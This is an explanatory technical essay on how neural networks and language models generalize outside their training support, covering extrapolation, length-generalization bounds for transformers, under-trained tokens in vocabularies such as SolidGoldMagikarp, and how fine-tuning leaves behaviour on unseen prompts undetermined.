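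They also found that random features models can fail on a very simple task. The correct output is always 1, and the first input, x₁, is always 1 in training. With the activation (1 + z)² and at least three possible values for each of the other inputs, the model converges to 0.6 + 0.4x₁ instead of the constant 1, so it outputs −0.2 when x₁ is −2. Encoding the values as evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane can restore the minimum-degree result. The simplest case of this encoding uses +1 and −1.

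These experiments date from before 2025 and used networks much smaller than current language models. We can't tell from them which of these solutions, if any, a current model would learn.

### Straight lines beyond the data

For continuous inputs, the usual concern is a value beyond the range of the training data. A ReLU network's output becomes linear once the input moves far enough in one direction. Each unit in the first layer outputs max(0, w·x + b), and as x moves away from the origin along a ray, w·x + b changes sign at most once. After that, the unit either outputs zero or grows linearly. The same eventually happens in later layers.

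This argument doesn't determine how soon the line begins or what slope it has. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2020) proves that for infinitely wide two-layer networks under idealised training, the slope along a ray gets within ε of its final value at a distance proportional to 1/ε. In the paper's experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became linear almost immediately outside the training range, and straight lines fitted to them explained more than 99% of the variance.

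A network that learns y = x² between −1 and 1 can fit it closely there and still fail at 3. If it continues in a straight line from x = 1 with the curve's slope at that point, which is 2, it predicts 5 instead of 9. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks also failed to extrapolate cosines and square roots. With suitable settings, the networks did extrapolate the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

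A ReLU network needs training data in enough directions to learn even a linear rule. The outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1) determine both weights of a linear regression, but a ReLU network can have one slope for positive values and another for negative ones. Xu and colleagues prove that the idealised network learns the linear rule exactly, on the whole plane, if training also includes (−1, 0) and (0, −1). More generally, with enough data it learns the rule if the training support is connected and reaches every direction from the origin, as a square around the origin does. In their experiments, networks made much larger errors when some input coordinates were always positive or always negative in training, or when one coordinate was constant.

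In a small test published in 2026, Nzoyem trained a standard network on a one-input function, cos(10x) + 0.5x, with a little noise added. The network's mean squared error was 0.0002 inside the training range and 2.37 outside it. Predicting only the trend, 0.5x, would give an error of about 0.5. But in a second task, predicting one air-quality sensor's readings from another's, the same type of network had a slightly lower error outside the training range (0.23) than inside it (0.32). The network's extrapolation may happen to match the relationship between the sensors there.

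### Reversion to a constant answer

Networks that process images and text, which have thousands of input dimensions, often behave differently. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that predictions tend to move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is usually close to the best answer a model could give without using the input. For an apple machine trained on the first orchard, that would be a 0.61 chance of being sweet, the average over all the orchard's apples.

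Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with three loss functions, using image networks and DistilBERT, a small language model. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier did this, the closer the network's predictions came to the constant. With one of the losses, the network predicts both a value and its uncertainty. The predicted uncertainty grew on unfamiliar inputs, so the effect isn't just that all outputs shrink.

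Their explanation has two parts:

1. Training adapts each layer's weights to a small set of directions in which the features of training inputs vary. Features of unfamiliar inputs line up less well with these directions, so the signal gets weaker from layer to layer.
2. Each layer also adds constant terms, called biases, that don't depend on the input. Once the signal is weak, these determine the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal in a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced something close to the best constant answer.

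They measured both effects in networks trained on small images, and proved versions of them for simplified ReLU networks.

The constant answer that Kang and colleagues found can be consistent with the straight lines that Xu and colleagues found, because the two groups change the inputs in different ways. Xu and colleagues use increasingly large input values, and a ReLU network's output can grow with them. Kang and colleagues rotate images, add noise or switch from photographs to sketches, which changes the pattern more than the size of the values. Their theory covers only inputs up to a fixed length.

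The best constant prediction depends on the loss, so an engineer can influence what the model falls back on. Kang and colleagues gave models 1 point for naming the correct one of ten classes, −4 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining. One model predicted the points for each option and chose the option with the highest prediction. Its best constant prediction is 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (−4) = −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier, which falls back on the class frequencies in training, never abstained and scored lower on unfamiliar images, although the two models did about equally well on familiar ones.

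However, this tendency to revert failed for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the model, and Kang and colleagues can't fully explain when it is reliable. They also measured unfamiliarity, not support, so some of their test inputs may have had a small positive training probability.

### A hundred networks, one training set

The random initial weights can affect a network's answers outside the support as much as they did for the two sensors. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small ReLU networks, which differed only in their random seed, on just two inputs, 0 with label 0 and 1 with label 1. All the networks predicted well on these inputs, but their predictions between 0 and 1 varied widely.

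Müller and colleagues then added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs and kept the labels. The networks' predictions for inputs between 0 and 1 became much more consistent. The noise gives the training distribution full support, so label 1 now has a correct probability for every input. That probability is about 0.00005 for an input of 0.4 and about 0.99995 for an input of 0.6.

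Only about one noisy input in 3.5 million crosses the midpoint, so the training data included almost no inputs near it. But the data included many inputs such as 0.1 and 0.9, and some around 0.2 and 0.8, so the networks' curves could differ much less in between. The new predictions are correct only if inputs near 0 have the same label as 0 and inputs near 1 have the same label as 1.

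## Which further assumptions allow correct answers outside the support?

Any method that reliably answers correctly outside the support needs an assumption that ties the inputs that training misses to the ones it covers.

Without such a tie, no guess is better than another. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for finite sets of inputs and outputs. All predictors that fit the training data have the same total test error when it is summed over every rule that agrees with the training labels. For example, if large green apples could all be sweet or all be sour, "sweet" and "sour" are each right in one case and wrong in the other.

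An assumption helps by ruling out some of these rules. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) sort the usual assumptions into three groups: the rule follows a formula with a few unknown numbers, as in the linear model that two inputs were enough to determine; the rule has some property everywhere, such as smoothness or periodicity; or a known mechanism, such as a law of physics, produces the rule.

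### Smoothness

Suppose a rule has the value 10 at the edge of the support, and its slope is always between −2 and 2. Half a unit beyond the edge, the value differs from 10 by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1, so it lies between 9 and 11. Five units beyond the edge, it could be anything from 0 to 20.

A gap between two covered regions is easier, because both edges limit the answer. Suppose the support stops at 1, where the value is 10, and resumes at 2, where the value is 11. At 1.5, the value must be within 9 to 11 based on the left edge and within 10 to 12 based on the right edge, so it must be between 10 and 11.

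The limit on the slope has to come from somewhere. Pfister and Bühlmann assume that the slope outside the support is never more extreme than the slopes inside it. Let m and M be the smallest and largest slopes inside the support. For an input x to the right of the support, each training input x₀ then gives two limits on f(x):

f(x₀) + m(x − x₀) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + M(x − x₀)

The analyst keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. The same idea works for higher derivatives, using Taylor's theorem, and for inputs with several dimensions.

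Suppose the truth is y = x² and training covers the inputs from 0 to 1, where the slope runs from 0 to 2. If the analyst assumes that the slope stays within that range beyond the data, the bounds on y at x = 1.5 are 1 and 2. The true value, 2.25, lies outside them because the slope keeps growing. If the analyst instead assumes that the second derivative stays within its training range, both bounds are 2.25, since the second derivative of x² is 2 everywhere. That assumption fails for y = x³, whose second derivative keeps growing. The training data can't show which assumption holds outside the support.

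If the assumption is true, the bounds always contain the right answer. Pfister and Bühlmann also show that, on a closed and bounded input space, some rules that satisfy the assumption come arbitrarily close to the bounds, so the assumption alone can't justify narrower ones. The two bounds coincide inside the support, so an analyst can use them without knowing exactly where the support ends. The gap between them measures how much a prediction depends on extrapolation.

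Some methods make this type of assumption implicitly. Nzoyem's WeightCaster, for example, assumes that the way its fitted lines change across the training range continues beyond the data, although he describes the method as free of inductive biases. It divides the training range into rings around a central point and fits a straight line in each. A single matrix turns the slope and intercept for one ring into those for the next, and the method extrapolates by applying that matrix repeatedly.

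On the small cosine test from the previous section, WeightCaster had a mean squared error of 0.35 outside the training range, compared with 2.37 for a standard network. On the air-quality data, its error was 0.14, compared with 0.23. But its uncertainty estimates were about as narrow outside the training range as inside it, so a user could not tell from them when the pattern had stopped.

### Symmetry

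A symmetry is a change to the input that has a known effect on the answer, often none. If such a change turns an unseen input into a seen one, the training data determine the answer for both.

In the task with three voters, voters 1 and 2 never both voted −1 in training, and none of the four networks recovered the majority rule. A learner restricted to rules that treat all voters alike can do better. The votes (−1, −1, +1) never occur in training, but (−1, +1, −1) does, which has the same votes in a different order. Its majority is −1, so the output for (−1, −1, +1) must also be −1.

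This symmetry doesn't help with (−1, −1, −1), because reordering three equal votes changes nothing. The learner also needs to know, for example, that reversing every vote reverses the result. Three votes of +1 elect +1, so three votes of −1 must elect −1.

A common symmetry for continuous inputs is a shift. If a rule repeats every unit, so that f(x) = f(x + 1), training on the inputs from 0 to 1 determines it on the whole real line. Netanyahu and colleagues mention two network designs that build in symmetries of space. A convolutional network can recognise a familiar pattern in a part of the image where it never appeared in training. In some networks for three-dimensional shapes, turning or moving the shape has a known effect on the output, which lets them handle shapes in unseen orientations.

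A symmetry that holds only approximately can lead to large errors far from the data. The cosine test function, cos(10x) + 0.5x, looks almost periodic over a short range. A learner that assumes it is periodic makes an error of about 0.31 one period beyond the data, and the error grows by that amount with each further period. Other symmetries fail for particular inputs. For example, a digit classifier that ignores rotation has to give 6 and 9 the same label.

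### Unseen inputs from familiar parts

Netanyahu and colleagues turn an input outside the support into a new combination of things that the model has seen. They write the new input x as

x = x′ + Δx,

where x′ is a training input, called the *anchor*, and Δx is the difference between x and the anchor. The method chooses an anchor for which Δx is close to a difference between two training inputs. If training covers the numbers from 0 to 10, for example, then 14 is 8 plus 6. The number 8 occurs in training, and so do pairs of numbers that are 6 apart. Only the combination is new.

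The model then predicts with a *bilinear* function. One network turns the difference into a list of p numbers, f(Δx), and another turns the anchor into a list of the same length, g(x′). The prediction is the sum of the products of matching entries.

A rule that doubles with every unit, y = 2ˣ, needs only one number in each list, since 2^(x′ + Δx) = 2^Δx · 2^x′. Suppose training covers the inputs from 0 to 4:

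| | Difference 1 | Difference 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | 4 (input 2) | 16 (input 4) |
| Anchor 3 | 16 (input 4) | Not in training (input 6) |

Each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, so the missing entry must be 16 × 16/4 = 64, which is the correct value of 2⁶. The rule y = x² needs three numbers for each row and three for each column, because (x′ + Δx)² = x′² + 2x′Δx + Δx² has three terms.

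The guarantee has three conditions, which correspond to features of this table:

- **Coverage:** training must cover three of the four blocks formed by two groups of anchors and two groups of differences, and the test inputs must fall within the four. A constant κ limits the density ratios involved.
- **Low rank:** some bilinear function with lists of length p must give the correct answer for every input and every anchor that the method might choose. The answers can't exceed a limit M in size.
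- **Enough variation:** in the block where training covers both groups, the correct lists must vary in all p directions. A number σ² measures how much they do. In the table, this means that the top-left entry can't be zero, since we divide by it.

If the loss is the squared error and the training risk is at most σ²/(4κ), then

test risk ≤ training risk · κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴).

With κ = 2 and M = σ = 1, the multiplier is 260, so a training risk of 0.0001 guarantees a test risk of at most 0.026. The multiplier is large, but the bound goes to zero with the training risk. Without these assumptions, the bound always includes the full test probability of the missing inputs.

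Netanyahu and colleagues tested the method on mathematical functions, three-dimensional point clouds and a simulated robot that had to reach goals outside the region it trained on. They report that it extrapolated on a wide range of these tasks. But the method needs a representation in which the difference between two inputs is meaningful, and it can extrapolate only a limited distance. If the training inputs run from 0 to 10, no two are more than 10 apart. An input of 25 is at least 15 from all of them, so the method has no suitable anchor for it.

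The apple example shows how predictions can go wrong when the low-rank condition is false. Small red apples are sweet with probability 0.9, large red ones with probability 0.2 and small green ones with probability 0.5. If each probability were a colour factor times a size factor, large green apples would be sweet with probability 0.2 × 0.5/0.9, or about 0.11, but the true probability is 0.7.

### Removing the wrong rule by iteration

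An assumption can also shrink the hypothesis class until only the correct rule fits. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, prove that this can happen when a model must produce its answer by applying the same function to its input many times.

The task has n points, and the true rule sends each point to the next one around a single loop. Training covers every point except one. If the model applies its function once, and that function can be anything, the model can fit the training data and send the missing point anywhere. If the model must apply its function k times, where k is larger than n − 1, the function can still be anything, but the model can no longer produce every rule.

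Take five points, 0 to 4, with the true rule 0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 0, and leave the point 4 out of training. There are four wrong rules that fit, which send 4 to 1, 2, 3 or 4. The argument removes them in two steps:

1. Whatever function the model uses, repeated application takes every point into a loop within four steps, because there are only five points. A rule made of more than four applications therefore sends every point directly into a loop. The rule with 4 → 2 doesn't do this. Its loop is 2 → 3 → 4 → 2, and the point 0 goes to 1, which is outside the loop. The rules with 4 → 3 and 4 → 4 fail in the same way.
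2. Only 4 → 1 is left, with the loop 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1. To produce a single loop of four points by applying a function k times, k and 4 must have no common factor. With k = 6, for instance, moving six places around a loop of four is the same as moving two, which splits it into two loops of two.

The true rule is a loop of five, so it remains possible only if k and 5 have no common factor. The number of applications therefore decides what the model can learn:

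| Applications | True rule possible? | Rule with 4 → 1 possible? | Answer for the missing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes, like every other rule | Could be anything |
| 5 | No | Yes | Always wrong |
| 6 | Yes | No | Always right |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Right or wrong |

For n points, the conditions are that k shares a factor greater than 1 with n − 1 but not with n. Xue and colleagues show that choosing n well can bring the share of values of k that meet these conditions as close to 1 as desired. With n = 2,311, at least three quarters of the values of k above 2,310 meet them.

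More iteration isn't always better. In the row for five applications, the model fits its training data perfectly but is certain to be wrong about the missing point. Xue and colleagues call the task a deliberately extreme toy example. They also trained transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. As the number of repetitions increased, accuracy on a different test distribution kept rising after accuracy on the training distribution had levelled off. The theorem doesn't directly explain this result, because it concerns the best rule in a class and not the rule that gradient descent finds.

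### From short inputs to long ones

In length generalization, the test inputs are longer than any training input, so covering more short inputs can't fill the gap.

Addition shows how training on short inputs could be enough to answer longer ones correctly. People add long numbers column by column, combining two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 in each column. This gives 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and all of them occur when adding numbers with one or two digits, if a missing digit counts as 0. If a learner knows that every column follows the same rule, these examples determine the sum of any two numbers. Without that knowledge, the examples don't determine the sums of three-digit numbers.

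Yang and colleagues study such problems in a framework without probabilities. The inputs arrive in a sequence of growing finite sets, called levels, which together include every input. For strings of text, level 5 might contain all strings of up to five letters. At each level, the learner receives the correct label of every input in that level. It succeeds if it outputs a rule correct on all inputs, including those at later levels. The number of levels it needs depends on the information it has in advance.

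If the possible rules form a list, even an infinite one, a learner can eventually find the true rule under any ordering of the inputs by always outputting the first rule on the list that fits the examples so far. Each wrong rule ahead of the true one gives a wrong answer on some input, and the learner rejects it once that input appears. This works for every rule that a computer program can express, because all programs can be listed. No learner can do this for a class of rules too large to list.

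The examples may not show whether the learner has found the correct rule. Suppose the possible rules for whole numbers are "never yes" and, for each number, "yes for this number only". A learner that tries "never yes" first is right from the start if that rule is true. But even after a million examples labelled "no", the next number could be the only "yes".

If the class is finite and the ordering is fixed, one level is enough no matter which rule is true. No single level is enough for an infinite class, because a finite set of inputs has only finitely many possible labellings, so some different rules must match on all of those inputs.

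Yang and colleagues prove that, with infinitely many inputs, no number of levels is enough for every ordering in any class of more than two rules. For example, the rules "yes if even", "yes if a multiple of 4" and "never yes" all answer "no" for odd numbers. If an ordering starts with a million odd numbers, one per level, all three rules are still possible after a million levels. A guarantee for learning from short to long strings therefore doesn't imply one for learning from easy to hard theorems, or from shallow to deep recursion, even with the same model.

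### How long the training strings must be

When strings are ordered by length, we can ask what length is enough for rules of a given complexity. The answer is clearest for *finite automata*, which read a string one letter at a time, move between a fixed number of states, and output "yes" or "no" according to the state they end in. For example, two states are enough to check whether a string contains an even number of a's.

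Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, state that the labels of all strings of up to 2q − 2 letters determine the rule, if some automaton with at most q states computes it. The reason is that two such automata that agree on all these strings agree on every string:

1. Put the two automata side by side, which gives at most 2q states. Split the states into two groups, those that answer "yes" and those that answer "no".
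2. Split the groups further whenever one more letter leads two states in the same group to different answers. Then allow two more letters, three more, and so on.
3. If allowing one more letter splits no group, longer strings won't split any either. Each extra letter before that point adds at least one group.
4. There are two groups at the start and at most 2q at the end, so the splitting stops after at most 2q − 2 letters. If the two starting states are still in the same group, the automata agree on every string.

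For ten states, strings of up to 18 letters are enough. Much shorter strings are not enough, because a ten-state automaton can reject every string of fewer than nine letters and accept all others. The number of strings can be large even when the required length is modest. With a two-letter alphabet, there are 524,287 strings of up to 18 letters. For 50 states, the required length is 98, and there are about 6 × 10²⁹ strings.

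The learner doesn't need to know q. It can output the automaton with the fewest states that fits the training data, and Chen, Ma and Li prove that this kind of learner needs the shortest possible training strings. Their results assume unlimited computing power.

Some classes, such as *context-free grammars*, have no computable bound. These grammars can describe nested structures such as balanced brackets. For any limit on the size of the grammar, some finite length is enough, but no program can calculate a sufficient length for every size limit. Such a program could be used to decide whether any two grammars describe the same strings, by comparing them on every string up to that length. No program can decide this for all pairs of grammars.

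### Bounds for transformers

Much of the work on transformers uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose operations count how often something has occurred so far in the input. Its programs describe rules that transformers can compute. Researchers have used it to predict the tasks on which transformers learn to handle inputs longer than those they were trained on.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that C-RASP programs with two or more layers have the same problem as grammars. Such programs can encode equations in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide whether every such equation has a solution. The bounds known for various classes are very different:

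| Possible rules | Training length that is enough |
|---|---|
| Automata with at most q states | 2q − 2 |
| Context-free grammars | No computable bound |
| C-RASP, one layer, precision T | Grows at most like T² |
| C-RASP, a restricted two-layer class with K heads | At most T to a power proportional to K |
| C-RASP, two or more layers in general | No computable bound |
| Fixed-precision transformers | Exponential in the size of the program |

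The last row covers transformers that store every number with a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. They correspond to a smaller part of C-RASP. The exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, because a short program can contain a large number. For example, one million takes only 20 digits to write in binary, but a learner needs a string of a million letters to tell "yes if there are at least a million a's" from "never yes".

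Training on every string up to a given length can take an enormous number of examples, since a two-letter alphabet has 2^1,000,000 strings of a million letters. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that it is enough to include strings with short descriptions, such as "a, repeated a million times". The required number of examples then grows exponentially with the size of the program, whereas the earlier bound was doubly exponential.

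This may explain why, in experiments, transformers did not extend the rule "an even number of a's, and at most 50" to longer strings. C-RASP can express this rule, so the theory predicts that they eventually will. Zetzsche and colleagues point out that the program for the rule grows with the limit of 50, so the number of examples needed could grow exponentially with the limit. For "more than 50 a's", the program only has to store the number 50, and the bound on the number of examples is polynomial in the limit. In their experiments, transformers extended rules of this second type much better. The explanation isn't conclusive, because an upper bound gives a number of examples that is enough, and a network may need fewer.

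Another approach is to require only approximately correct answers. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, study this for a simplified one-layer transformer. They find that how long the training inputs must be grows polynomially with the size of the weights, the vocabulary size, the inverse of the tolerated error and the period of any repeating pattern in how the model uses positions.

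### A few long strings or many short ones

The bounds so far assume that the learner sees the label of every input up to some length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) instead considers random samples. It studies fixed-precision transformers with any number of layers and compares the true rule with the learned one, assuming that a transformer computes each.

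A single automaton can track both transformers as they read a string, and it enters a special state once their outputs differ. Information that enters a transformer's memory stays there, so the automaton never returns to a state it has left and changes state at most C times, where C depends on the two transformers. If a long string makes the outputs differ, we can delete every letter that left the state unchanged and get a string of at most C letters that also makes them differ. Two transformers that agree on all strings of up to C letters therefore agree on every string.

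A random string of C letters rarely takes the automaton all the way, though. With an alphabet of s letters, each random letter moves it forward with probability at least 1/s, unless it has reached a state it can never leave. A string of K letters therefore brings it to such a final state with at least the probability a of getting C or more successes in K trials, each with chance 1/s. For N training strings, the error on strings of any length from K upwards is at most

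constant/(N · a),

with a constant that depends on the sizes of the transformers, the alphabet and the required confidence.

Suppose s = 2 and C = 10. Then a is 1/1,024 when K = 10 and about 0.59 when K = 20, so doubling the length of the training strings cuts the required number by a factor of about 600. Lengthening them further helps little, because a can't exceed 1.

Henry and colleagues trained networks with ordinary gradient-based methods and tested them on strings five times as long as the training strings. The tasks included checking whether every letter of an alphabet had occurred. Longer training strings greatly reduced the number of examples needed, as the theory predicts. More complex rules needed more and longer examples, while network size made little difference. However, the theory leaves out position information, and its constants are too large to give realistic lengths for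 a real model.

### Why a trained network may ignore the extra digits

Most of these guarantees concern an idealised learner. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the C-RASP guarantees assume a procedure that selects a solution that works at all lengths whenever C-RASP can express one. Gradient descent may choose a different solution. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but failed on 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers did generalise to 60-digit ones.

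The bias towards minimum degree is one possible reason. Chen, Yang and colleagues describe short inputs as long ones whose extra positions hold a fixed value. A learner with this bias tends to learn a rule that ignores positions that were fixed in training. After training on three-digit additions, it might ignore every digit to the left of the hundreds place, and so answer 345 instead of 2,345 for 1,234 + 1,111.

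The way a model represents positions can affect whether it answers correctly outside the support. Chen, Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified form of attention that depends only on positions and a hint about the size of the problem. With *absolute* positions, each place in the input has its own weights, so training on short inputs provides no information about the weights for later places. With *relative* positions, the model uses only the distance between two places, so a weight learned on early digits also applies to later ones. Both versions are still biased toward low-degree rules, but they build those rules from different parts, so a rule that is simple in one version can be complicated in the other. Relative positions therefore help only if the task follows the same rule at each position.

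The input format can also hinder generalization. If the numbers in a sum are written without padding, the distance between two digits in the same column depends on the length of the first number. Chen, Yang and colleagues designed a position encoding for this case, and in their experiments it generalized better than ordinary relative position encodings.

They also discuss earlier work in which a tiny share of long examples greatly improved length generalization. This is consistent with their impossibility theorem, which applies only when training contains no long inputs. Once a few five-digit additions appear in training, a rule that ignores everything after the third digit no longer fits the training data.

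## Where do inputs with zero training probability arise in language models?

A language model gives every possible text a positive probability, which is easy to confuse with full support. At each step, the model computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary (a *token* is one of the text fragments that it reads and writes). The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

q(i) = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ), with the sum running over all tokens j.

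A softmax language model gives every token a positive probability of coming next, because exponentials are always positive. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities, so it is positive too. This is true even of an untrained model with random weights. Full support, however, is a property of the source of the training text, and we can't determine from the softmax formula which prompts that source can produce.

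### Continuations of impossible prefixes

A language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. Each *prefix*, the text up to some point, is therefore an input, and the next token is its label. The excess risk under cross-entropy becomes

Σ P(prefix) · KL(p(·|prefix) ‖ q(·|prefix)), with the sum running over all prefixes,

where P(prefix) is the probability that a training text begins with that prefix. As with any other input, a prefix with probability zero adds nothing to the sum.

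*Position* (2024) gives an example in which every training text is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab or aaabbb. In these texts, the two letters are equally frequent and every a comes before every b. No training text begins with abaa, because it has a's after a b. Two models with the same training loss, however low, could continue it differently. One might add bb, which makes the letters equally frequent, and the other might add a hundred more a's.

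*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) uses the term *rule extrapolation* for cases where a model still follows one rule of a grammar after the prompt has broken another. It reports that transformers can do this much better than chance on some synthetic grammars. The loss doesn't reward this behavior, so it must result from implicit bias.

With real text, it is usually impossible to show that a prefix has zero probability. Web pages contain typing errors, random passwords and lists of test strings, so a prompt that nobody has written yet may still have a small positive probability. Tokens are easier to check because an engineer can count how often each one occurs in the training data. If a token never occurs there, neither does any prompt that contains it.

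### Tokens that the training text never produces

Most language models get their vocabulary from *byte-pair encoding*. The algorithm starts with single bytes, repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, and stops when the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Engineers usually run it on a smaller dataset than the one they use to train the model. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, describe several ways in which this leaves tokens with few or no occurrences in the model's own training data:

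- The tokenizer's data can contain text that the model's data lack. In StarCoder2, a code model with public tokenizer data, several long tokens come from a single document that repeats a string of Latin filler text.
- Merging leaves fragments behind. GPT-2's vocabulary has one token for the username TheNitromeFan and another for TheNitrome. Text with the full username produces the longer token, so the shorter one hardly ever occurs.
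- UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, uses only 243 of the 256 possible bytes, but many vocabularies include all 256.

A token's *embedding* is the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Many models have separate embeddings for input and output. In these models, training examples change a token's input embedding only if the token occurs in their input. The input embedding of an unseen token therefore keeps its random initial value or shrinks towards zero under weight decay, as the smoke detector's weight did.

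The output embedding behaves differently. The score of token i is the dot product of its output embedding eᵢ with a vector h that the model computes from the prefix. If i is not the correct next token, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes its output embedding as follows:

eᵢ ← eᵢ − η · q(i) · h

An unseen token is never the correct next token, so every training step pushes its output embedding away from the hidden state h, and the output embeddings of all unseen tokens drift in a similar direction. The loss therefore teaches the model never to output the token after ordinary text, but it doesn't determine how the model should process the token as input. If a model has *tied* embeddings, which means it uses the same vectors for input and output, the way it processes an unseen token is a by-product of learning not to output it.

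### Finding and counting them

Land and Bartolo use these effects to find under-trained tokens. If a model has separate input and output embeddings, they rank its tokens by the length of their input embedding vectors, shortest first. If the embeddings are tied, they average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused and rank the other tokens by how closely their embeddings point in the direction of that average. They then test the top 2% with repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next. They confirm a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% on all of these prompts.

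On OLMo, a model with public training data, the method's token rankings closely matched how often each token had occurred in training. Testing 49,575 tokens, nearly the whole vocabulary, confirmed 191 as under-trained, and testing only the top-ranked 2% found more than 90% of them.

The results for other models vary widely:

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
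| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's own | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | Taken from GPT-2 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built on the model's own training data | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Taken from GPT-NeoX | 178 | 0.35% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Extended from an OpenAI tokenizer | 2,450 | 1.6% |

The GPT-NeoX tokenizer had very few under-trained tokens when the model was trained on the same data as the tokenizer, and many more when OLMo's developers used it for a model trained on different data. Similarly, GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's tokenizer with different training data, has three times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL. Land and Bartolo confirmed the best-known example, SolidGoldMagikarp, in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

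A confirmed token does not necessarily have zero training probability. Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 tokens in Google's Gemma 2B but only 800 in Gemma 7B, although both models have vocabularies of 256,000 tokens. The larger model may need fewer examples to learn a token, in which case many of the 3,161 are rare in the training data rather than absent from it.

*MUTANT* (2025) avoids this uncertainty by adding dummy tokens that never occur in training, then looking for real tokens with similar embeddings. It compares two tokenizers that share the first 90% of their vocabulary. The last 10% consists of multi-word tokens in one and additional word fragments in the other. The tokenizer with multi-word tokens had far fewer tokens resembling the dummies.

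### Newer models

Newer models still fail on some tokens. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 could not explain or repeat certain Chinese tokens, although the older GPT-4-turbo repeated the same text perfectly. The newer models share a vocabulary that contains these phrases as single tokens, while GPT-4-turbo uses a different vocabulary.

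Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, examined the embeddings of gpt-oss, two models whose weights OpenAI published. Of the 201,088 tokens reported in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, about 936 had very short embeddings. Nearly all of these were reserved tokens or raw bytes, which ordinary text doesn't produce.

But tokens with long embeddings can also cause problems. Finke found Chinese spam phrases with unusually long embeddings, and the models could not translate many of these phrases. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The related meaning suggests that the token occurred in training, though probably not often. A commenter on Finke's post adds that a short embedding indicates an unused token only if weight decay was applied to the embeddings and the model doesn't tie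 its input and output embeddings.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report the largest counts in *GlitchPatch*. They asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. On repetition alone, Qwen3.8-27B failed on 16,884 tokens (6.8% of its vocabulary), Gemma 4 31B on 21,740 (8.3%) and GLM-4.7-Flash on 12,204 (7.9%). This test is much easier to fail than Land and Bartolo's, so the figures don't show that the problem has grown since 2024. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 11,733 tokens, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 in the closely related Llama 3 8B. A model can fail to copy a string exactly for many reasons besides never having seen its token.

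Tang and colleagues also show that models can often handle another kind of input with zero training probability. A tokenizer normally splits a text in only one way, so training leaves out the other splits unless developers deliberately vary them. When a model received "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, as a single token, it described a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues replaced such tokens with sequences of ordinary tokens that spell the same text, testing several candidates to choose each sequence. This fixed 85% of the faulty tokens on average. Undoing only the last merge instead fixed between 38% and 44% in three models. Unfamiliar splits therefore often work better than an under-trained token, but not reliably enough to pick one without testing it.

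### Two behaviours that fit the same fine-tuning data

*Fine-tuning* continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, often with prompts that are very similar to each other. Most other prompts have zero probability under the fine-tuning distribution, but the model already has some behaviour on them from earlier training. The fine-tuning loss does not determine whether that behaviour changes.

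Suppose every fine-tuning prompt tells the model to answer in English. A model that follows language instructions and a model that always answers in English both fit these data perfectly. They differ only when a prompt asks for another language.

Researchers have run many experiments of this type, mostly on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. They used training prompts on which the model already showed the desired behaviour at least 95% of the time, so fine-tuning had little left to teach it. They then tested whether it still followed instructions that never occurred in fine-tuning. To exclude models that had simply broken, they required more than 90% of the original score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The outcomes were hard to predict:

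| Instruction in fine-tuning | Instruction in testing | Did the model stop following the instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in English | Answer in Spanish | Yes |
| Answer in Spanish | Answer in English | No |
| Answer in English, French or German | Answer in Spanish | No |
| Answer in English, British English or Scottish English | Answer in Spanish | Yes |
| Mention elephants | Mention cats | No |
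| Mention plants | Mention animals | Yes |

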